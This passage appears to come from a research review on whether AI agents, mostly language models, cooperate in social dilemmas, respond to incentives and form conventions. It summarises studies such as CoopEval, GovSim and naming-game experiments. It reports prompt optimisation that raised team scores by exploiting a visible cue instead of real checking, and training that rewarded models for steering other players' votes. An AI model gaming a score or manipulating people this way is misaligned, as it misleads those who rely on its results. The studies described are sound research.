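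Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, support the explanation. In the first, agents met only other learning agents. In the second, the pool stayed varied, but the researchers told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In each ablation, both types of agent tested fell back to mutual defection over ten runs, with a payoff of about 0 a round instead of 1. The second result is more informative because an agent that knows it faces a learner doesn't have to watch and adapt. It can defect against all learners, which leaves them no adaptation to shape.

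One of the two learning methods was closely related to the one that trained agents in Cleanup. The other trained a network to predict moves and rewards, used it to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and shifted the agent's choices towards the better action. The first method was less stable. When two extortioners using it trained together, they moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection.

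These agents were small recurrent networks, not language models. Each had 128 hidden units, had seen only records of this one game, and could choose between two moves but not use language. The games also always ended after 100 rounds, which in theory should make cooperation unravel from the last round backwards. Weis and colleagues considered their networks too small for this to matter, but a large language model can keep track of 100 rounds.

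They suggest that the result will carry over to large models, which already learn in context and train on diverse material. The evidence from language models so far is less encouraging. When Piche and colleagues trained agents against stored earlier versions of themselves without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run. But earlier versions of one agent are much less varied than strategies drawn at random, so this wasn't a fair test of the idea.

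### Who pays for useful work

Even agents on the same team can have conflicting interests if one bears the cost of helping another. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 for teams whose members can't see how hard the others work. Suppose an hour of extra effort costs a worker 4 and adds 10 to the output that five workers share equally. The team gains, but the worker gets back only 2. In general, effort is worthwhile for the team if its benefit exceeds its cost, but worthwhile for the worker only if

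worker's share × benefit > cost

Economists call the resulting temptation to slack moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns it into a text game. Two agents each choose one of several options with visible values. One of an agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must pay a fee and give up an easy task worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose their best safe option.

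In one version, scripted partners ensured that the team would succeed if the agent checked and fail if it didn't. Malenfant then varied the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward. Checking increases the agent's own reward once its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee, so with a fee of 0.10 it needs a share above 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly at this threshold, with an average error of 0.013 across nine fees. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the threshold but still checked in 46.3 per cent of the cases where doing so reduced its own reward. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of them. Both calculated the payoffs correctly, and their explanations sometimes put the other agent's safety first. A model that follows its own reward more closely can therefore be a worse teammate.

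Optimising for the team's success doesn't necessarily solve this. Malenfant used a program called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score without changing its weights. With the new prompts, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the agents almost stopped helping each other, as the rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the original game, the unsafe option was the one with the highest visible value, and the prompts instructed the model to avoid that option and take the next best. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of value, and to zero when the unsafe option was the one with the lowest value.

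Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, creates several versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no visible clue works in all of them. It then replays each episode with and without the check:

value of checking = reward with the check − best reward without it

An agent earns credit only if this value is positive in every version. Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, CREDIT rewards only effects that help. With CREDIT's prompts, Muse checked and succeeded every time in all three arrangements of the game. OLMo-7B, a weaker model, succeeded 42.2 per cent of the time in the original game, compared with 2.9 per cent under GEPA. Its remaining failures with CREDIT came largely from passing on or using the warnings badly. The method requires replaying an episode with a different choice, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible in a real negotiation.

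Credit assignment, or working out which actions contributed to a result, gets harder in longer conversations. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players with secret roles argue and vote. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the average reward in Werewolf rose to 0.88 during training but fell to 0.38 by the end. A win depends on dozens of remarks and votes, most of them by other players, so it is hard to tell from a win which of the model's own remarks helped.

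Narrower rewards worked better. When the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for identifying each Avalon player's secret team, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. But designers then have to decide which social skills to reward, much as earlier researchers had to choose guilt or envy for their agents in Cleanup. The researchers also rewarded the model for steering other players' votes, a skill that helps dishonest players as much as honest ones.

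### Whether reward wears away human norms

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split point to a deeper objection. If language models are a good starting point because they have absorbed human norms, training them by reward may remove those norms.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in ordinary training, which doesn't involve other agents. They compared three stages of seven model families: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after supervised training on example answers; and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In one of these games, a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. When the models could see up to 40 past rounds, base models did this about 54 per cent of the time, models after supervised training about 14 per cent, and the final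 models about 10 per cent.

Most of the fall in cooperation came before any training on rewards or preferences, so reinforcement learning is not the main cause here. It is also unclear how much of a cooperative norm the base models had to lose. A player who chose at random would pay half the time, and the base models' rate hardly changed when the benefit to others more than halved. They may have been cooperating from habit or barely taking the game into account, so their high rate isn't good evidence that they cared about the other players.

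*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's choices, using records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Models given further training almost always predicted people worse than their base models did. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in one generation to 0.16 three generations later.

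In the same study, Centaur, a model trained further on records of human choices, predicted people better than before, by 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments it hadn't seen. So further training can also make a model more like people, if that is what it rewards. This wouldn't be enough to make a model cooperate, since people also free-ride and break agreements. But developers could reward cooperation while keeping the model close to human behaviour, much as Diplomacy researchers rewarded an agent for winning and penalised it for straying too far from human play. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero so that their models could move further from where they had started. This may do no harm when two programs share an owner and a reward, but it would leave agents that have to deal with strangers without the most direct protection against losing what they learned from people.

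## Do language-model agents respond to incentives and to their partners?

A language-model agent that cooperates may be responding to the payoffs and to its partner's behaviour, or it may have learned in training to share whenever a situation looks like a test of sharing. Such a habit works well among agents that all have it. But it wastes money when cooperation achieves nothing, and partners can exploit it, as greedy agents exploited the agents that Piche and colleagues had trained on a joint reward.

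### How to tell a habit from a response

If two copies of a model cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they might be playing tit for tat or cooperating whatever their partner does. Neither copy ever sees its partner defect, so both policies produce the same record, however many games the researchers run.

To tell the policies apart, researchers have to change the game or the partner. They can change the payoffs so that cooperation no longer helps anyone and check whether the agent stops cooperating. They can also replace the partner with a fixed-rule script, calculate the agent's best reply and compare it with what the agent does.

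An agent that doesn't choose the most profitable reply may be acting from habit, but it may also dislike risk, care about the other players or have miscalculated. The best evidence of a habit is therefore cooperation that lowers the agent's own payoff and helps nobody.

### Two early experiments

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games with each other and with simple scripted players. In one prisoner's dilemma, the scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first-round defection. Defecting scored more points, since the partner would cooperate regardless, and constant defection is an equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. But when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the other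 player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three, even though the payoffs and the partner's moves hadn't changed.

GPT-4 did worse in a version of the concert game, where both players want to meet but prefer different events. Its partner alternated between the two events, as people often do, while GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and so missed half the meetings. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five. But it began to alternate too, from round six, only when they had it make this prediction before each choice.

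*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The group can therefore take half the stock each month without shrinking it, which is 10 tons each from a full lake. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 remain and double to 80. After a second month at that rate, 20 remain and double to 40, and the agents can empty the lake in the third.

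GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most of the smaller models never did. Some of these failures probably reflect poor arithmetic rather than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch outside the simulation, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. The researchers then added a sentence to the agents' memories saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups survived four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues attribute the improvement to a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they had trouble working out themselves.

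As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes, all five agents in a run use the same model, so a group that preserves the lake might do so from habit. Piatti and colleagues partly tested this by giving four agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch, then adding a newcomer, also run by GPT-4o, instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The models are now old, but researchers still use the simulation, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

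### Paying when there is nothing to protect

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much stricter test. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining units. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all their remaining units with probability p.

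If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 40(1 − p), which is more than 20 when p is below 1/2 and less when p is above it. To maximize its average payoff, a group should therefore contribute nothing at low risk and exactly 120 units at high risk. When p is zero, contributing helps nobody, so neither fear of the catastrophe nor concern for the others can explain a contribution.

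The researchers tested one model from each of five companies, choosing models that people might use to run many agents at once. In groups of identical copies, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

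Four models also contributed when there was no risk. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but its usual share at 10 per cent risk, so its contributions depended on whether there was any risk but not on how high the risk was.

The original prompt mentioned a "climate account" and said the group must reach its target, but gave the players no personal goal. Replacing these words with neutral ones made little difference. The researchers then added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution, out of 40.

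| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no risk | 0.0 | 20.9 | 37.4 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Own payoff as goal, no risk | 0.2 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Own payoff as goal, 10% risk | 7.7 | 19.8 | 36.7 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| Own payoff as goal, 90% risk | 20.1 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

When given a goal, most models stopped contributing when they had nothing to gain, so their earlier contributions depended on what goal they assumed when the instructions didn't state one. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. The other models' behaviour at low risk isn't clearly a mistake, because a very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

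In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether a player would earn more on average by contributing the fair share and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. Similarly, GPT-4 had predicted its partner's moves in the concert game but hadn't acted on the prediction.

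### Scripted partners and mixed groups

Huynh and colleagues next placed one model among five scripted players. With three choices in each of ten rounds, the model had 59,049 possible sequences of moves, so the researchers could check them all to find the best. The best reply is to contribute nothing if the other five never contribute, because the model can't reach the target alone, or if they always contribute 4, because they reach it without help by the sixth round. No model consistently contributed nothing in these two cases. Counting games with other scripts, the models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply happened to be the fair share.

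That comparison is a little harsh, because the model wasn't told that its partners were scripted and might reasonably contribute early to see how they would react. Contributions made after the outcome was certain are better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing then. Qwen3-235B contributed another 12.1 units on average with partners who gave nothing, and Grok 4.20 contributed another 16.2 with partners who gave the maximum. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors.

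The models responded to their partners. When the other players contributed fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. The level of risk, alone or in combination with the type of partner, explained at most 5 per cent, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always made the best reply.

Playing with other models also exposed weaknesses that had not appeared when models played with copies of themselves. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, because nearly every player contributed exactly 2 units in every round. When a Qwen3-235B player replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the other players had left no margin for a missed contribution.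 GPT-5.6 Luna, playing with five Grok 4.20 players, cut its contribution to 10.5 units and relied on theirs.

Larger models can respond to incentives much more precisely. In Malenfant's game about checking a partner's task, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its behaviour almost exactly where a higher fee made checking unprofitable. Part of the difference may be due to the model, since Huynh and colleagues used smaller or non-reasoning ones. The game may also matter, because Malenfant's agent had to compare a fee with its share of a reward, and its partner followed a script that guaranteed what would happen next. In the collective-risk game, a player also has to guess what five others will do over ten rounds, and splitting the target equally is an easy answer that doesn't require calculating the risk.

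### Long memories

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents often cooperated less when they had a longer record of past play, even though more evidence about a partner should help an agent respond well. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Copies of seven models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance after each round that another would follow. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one, but the player who named it also takes a bonus from the other.

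In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the model saw more past rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or more, except with some very short histories. The same model could fall in either group, depending on the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whether it saw one past round or 80, but in the public goods game its cooperation fell from 75 per cent with two visible rounds to 4 per cent with 80. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed above 97 per cent in the public goods game but fell from 89 to 8 per cent in the traveller's dilemma.

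Liu and colleagues then tested whether the length of the record or its content was responsible. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the models were responding to the record's content. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, would look only at the latest round. The result doesn't necessarily show that the models reason about their partner, because the record also contained the model's own moves, and a model that merely continued the pattern would behave the same way.

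The researchers also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner. Forgetting works as a crude form of forgiveness here, because an agent with a short memory soon stops seeing an old defection.

Cooperation generally declined more when models wrote out their reasoning. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Its reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another defection easier to justify. Always cooperating isn't clearly better, though, because an agent with a fixed habit would do the same.

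The same doubt applies to the proposed remedy. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term future, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent, and it also rose in the three games outside the training. The researchers had selected the examples for their reasoning rather than their final decision, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think ahead or just to cooperate. A few games against a partner who always defects could show which it learned, but high scores among copies of the model can't.

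### Reasoning and giving

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) studied reasoning in simpler games that the models played only once. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so they always earn more by keeping their points.

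GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of games when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one case they included the instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the steps may have added a goal that the question lacked. The researchers also compared existing models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

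| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in all four model families, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning, while DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without it.

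A player who defects in a game played once is responding correctly to its own payoffs. The drawback of calculated self-interest appears when players meet again. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. However, Li and Shirado told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave o1 less reason to build trust than a clear promise of further rounds would have.

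The study's mixed groups give its best evidence on whether the models act from habit or respond to their partners. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. So even GPT-4o's generosity depended partly on how others behaved, though it had looked like a fixed habit when GPT-4o played with copies of itself. Cooperation still fell overall in groups with two of each model, from 57.5 per cent to below 50.

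### Changing the rules of the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests incentives more directly, by keeping the agents and the basic game the same and changing the rules around them. It used the same four types of game as the memory study and six models, each told to maximise its own points. In the one-off games, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

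The researchers then added one of several mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, which is high enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation.

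With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. One version shows only the partner's own recent games. The other also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can help a player tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them according to a plan they all know. Suppose the plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect otherwise. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too.

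With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If each defector must give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns a player 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation between rational players, except the simpler form of reputation, for which they have a slightly weaker result. In practice, the mechanisms' effects differed greatly. In the table, a score of 0 means everyone defects, and 1 means everyone cooperates.

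| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

These results are the strongest evidence that language models respond to incentives. The same models defect in one version of a game and mostly cooperate in another, which a fixed habit can't explain. In their written reasoning, the models also usually justified cooperation by pointing to their own gain. Contracts may have worked best because they state the new incentives explicitly, whereas an agent that relies on reputation has to work out what past behavior implies.

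The last column shows what happened when models that earned more became more common, as they might if users switched to successful agents. This removed the only model that sometimes cooperated when there was no mechanism, but favoured models that cooperated with each other when there was one. The models did not learn, so only their shares of the population changed. The outcome also depends on which models meet. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of only six agents, the model that contributed least did best, and at 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target less often than if models had been chosen at random.

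Some of the responses in CoopEval made little sense. In games with reputation, models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. In follow-up work, Tewolde and others gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Similarity can be a good reason to cooperate, since similar agents tend to make the same choice, and cooperation generally rose with the score. But arbitrary scores had nearly the same effect as scores from a meaningful comparison, so the models were responding to the number regardless of what it measured.

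### Why the results conflict

GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-off prisoner's dilemmas but in only about half of those in CoopEval. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this gap, because CoopEval told GPT-4o to maximise its own points and had it reason before answering. Huynh and colleagues found that stating a goal could nearly stop pointless contributions, and Li and Shirado found that extra reasoning steps alone made GPT-4o less generous.

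Changing the story around a game can also affect the result. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in a one-off prisoner's dilemma presented as sharing between friends. Its explanation was that the friends would have no later chance to repair their trust. For a selfish player, the lack of a later round is a reason to defect, because the other player can't punish them.

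Results on forgiveness conflict as well. Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 unforgiving, while a 2025 study by Fontana and others, cited by Tewolde and colleagues, found earlier models more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding a single sentence about mistakes to the prompt made GPT-4 forgiving, so a small difference in setup could explain why the two studies disagree.

The findings on memory are easier to reconcile. CoopEval found that under repetition it made no difference whether models saw two, three or four past rounds, and most of the decline in the memory study came with longer histories. There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-20B, which CoopEval didn't test. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92 per cent with two visible rounds to 36 per cent with five.

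Models can also match people's overall response to changing payoffs. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that calibrated models reproduced average human cooperation across a range of games without being told to play particular characters. A fixed habit of cooperating would not easily explain this result. But an average can match even if no individual agent adapts to its partner, and the models needed calibration first.

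### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that can respond to a known partner may still struggle with a stranger. The 2024 Concordia contest tested for this in much the same way that Melting Pot had tested reinforcement learners. In some tests, most players were copies of an entrant's agent, and in others a single copy played among strangers. The strangers included naive altruists, stubborn characters, players who cooperated only if others did, and some of the best agents from other teams.

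*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* attributes much of the best agents' advantage over the simple baseline to their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents didn't always follow the strategy their designers had written, and some got distracted from their task or made selfish decisions.

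Several entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the 14 final ones. They may have tuned their code to the practice scenarios, just as a reinforcement learner can adapt too closely to its training partners. The final scenarios changed the setting as well as the partners, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar partners.

To respond well to a stranger, an agent has to predict what the stranger will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested such predictions on 91 bargaining agents that students had built around two versions of one model. A predictor saw up to 16 of an agent's earlier games and had to forecast the agent's next offer or whether it would accept one. Leading language models that answered directly did worse than a program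 that combined facts about the game, the dialogue and the internal activity of a small language model. Predictions based on the small model's internal activity were also better than the ones it stated, another sign that language models can contain useful information that their answers don't reflect. But the program had an advantage over the leading models, because it had also learned from tens of thousands of games by other agents.

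### Compared with reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learning trains agents to increase their reward, so their behaviour depends on the payoffs. In the collective-risk game at zero risk, every contribution would lower an agent's reward, so training would push its contributions towards zero. The agents in Gathering attacked each other more when apples were scarce, although nobody had told them about scarcity. A language model usually receives the payoffs only as text in its prompt, and it need not act on them.

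But learning from reward doesn't guarantee the best response. Independent learners settle on mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where reciprocity would earn them more. Willis and colleagues' agents kept eating red mushrooms when green ones would have given them more reward in the long run.

A reinforcement learner also responds mostly during training. An agent trained only at 10 per cent risk would probably go on contributing nothing if the risk rose to 90 per cent, because it would have had no incentive to learn to contribute. The berry-planting agents couldn't settle on a new colour when the majority's taste changed from one episode to the next, and cooks trained in a single kitchen delivered nothing in new ones. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for a particular mechanism, so it is hard to say what would count as the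 same agent under another mechanism. A language model can read the terms of a contract it has never seen and often act on them sensibly, which made their comparison possible.

Agents can learn to respond during a game if their training requires it, as Weis and colleagues' agents did. But those agents could adapt in only one game, whereas the language models in CoopEval could at least attempt every game and mechanism the researchers described to them.

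## Do groups of language models form norms or repeat learned ones?

In CoopEval, researchers supplied the mechanisms that made cooperation worthwhile. In several experiments, groups of language models appear to make their own rules, as people do. Researchers disagree about whether these rules come from the agents' interactions or from the models' training text.

### Three meanings of "emergence"

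A claim that a norm or convention "emerged" can mean invention, choice or recital.

A group invents a norm when it arrives at a rule that none of its members had before. The best evidence would be a rule that is absent from the training text and that no model follows on its own. Agents trained from scratch can meet this standard because they have no training text. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Calvano and others in which pricing algorithms learned by reinforcement to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars.

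Choice means the group settles on one of several rules that its members already know or the experimenter has listed. Different groups should then end up with different rules, even in similar conditions. A survey of more than 300 Indian villages found this pattern in sharecropping, where a labourer gives the landowner part of the harvest in return for using the land. Almost everyone in a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

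Recital means that each model follows a rule it learned from human text and would follow it without the group. Anagnou and Salge's example is a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Zhu and others gave a model a question it could answer correctly, but first listed the same wrong answer from several invented participants. The model often switched to the wrong answer. The participants were only lines of text, so they could not approve or disapprove of anything the model did. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated regularity", a pattern that human communities once upheld but the agents never have.

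They propose three tests for a norm. A researcher first checks whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike, then removes their means of rewarding or punishing each other to see whether the pattern disappears. Finally, the researcher repeats the experiment many times to see whether groups settle on different patterns. All three tests should measure what agents do, because a language model may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

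### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

The best-known experiment on conventions among language models uses the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows an agent its last five interactions, including both players' choices and its own points. It describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters each time so that agents couldn't coordinate by picking the first one.

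With three of the four models, every agent in a group was using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual agents already overwhelmingly preferred it. With the list of ten letters, which left out A, different runs ended with different letters, as one would expect if groups were making a choice.

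Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first turn, which is not significantly different from half, and 56.3 per cent of the time by its third. The difference came from how the model reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Agents therefore came to choose M more often, met it more often and had more success with it.

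Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that is absent in individual agents. The bias is absent from an agent's first choice, but a researcher can find its source by giving a single model invented memories and recording its answers. Interaction produces the group's preference by putting agents into situations where an existing quirk of the model affects their choices.

The researchers also tested how firmly groups held to a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, such a committed minority needs to make up about 25 per cent of the group to overturn a convention. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2. It took more of these agents to overturn a convention when the group was using the letter its model favoured. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter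 abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these results may only reflect what the models had read about coordination games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols probably wouldn't rule this out, because a model can still recognise the game's structure.

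The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. With a single partner, sticking to the first letter that works makes sense. But if all 24 agents did so, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the group would never agree. The agents agreed because they kept adjusting to new partners. The researchers also point out that an agent reciting a known solution would keep an established convention, whereas these agents gave it up when enough others used a different letter.

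Both sides are partly right. The training text may well explain why the agents try to match and repeat what works, but it can't explain why one group settles on one letter and the next group on another. The experiment therefore supports emergence in the sense of a group choosing a norm. It doesn't show that groups invent norms, because the researchers supplied the letters and the reward for matching.

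Agreement alone is also weak evidence of social ability. In 1997, Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents reached conventions using a rule that only compared the rewards from two actions. Language models seem to rely less on rewards to reach agreement. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 GPT-4o agents came to favour one of three names in a game with no explicit rewards.

Whether the result is a norm depends on the definition. Anagnou and Salge count the shared letter as a norm because both players lose points when their letters differ. But nobody disapproves of an agent that picks another letter, so the shared letter is more like the convention of driving on the right than a rule backed by disapproval, such as staying off the hard shoulder.

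### Larger groups have less choice

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that even this kind of choice can disappear as a group grows. They used a naming game with two words and a memory of five interactions, which gives 1,365 possible memories. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with the model itself.

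In small groups, a few chance matches early on could decide the result, so either word might win. Chance mattered less as groups grew, and the model's slight bias towards one word decided the outcome. With one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the researchers increased the group size. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

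The favoured word wasn't always the one a single agent preferred. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". So a group's result can be predictable even when it differs from what each agent would say alone. But because repeated runs all end the same way, the group is no longer choosing between conventions, and the result fails Anagnou and Salge's third test. A small experiment in which groups settle on different conventions may therefore be a poor guide to what thousands of copies of the same model would do.

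### Generosity across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied the rule of giving to those who have given to others. Following this rule requires an agent to give up resources, whereas agreeing on a letter does not. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, one member of every pair decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so a donor can gain only if its reputation leads another agent to give to it later. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

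Before playing, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. After the game, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions. The process continues for ten generations. All the agents in a group use the same model.

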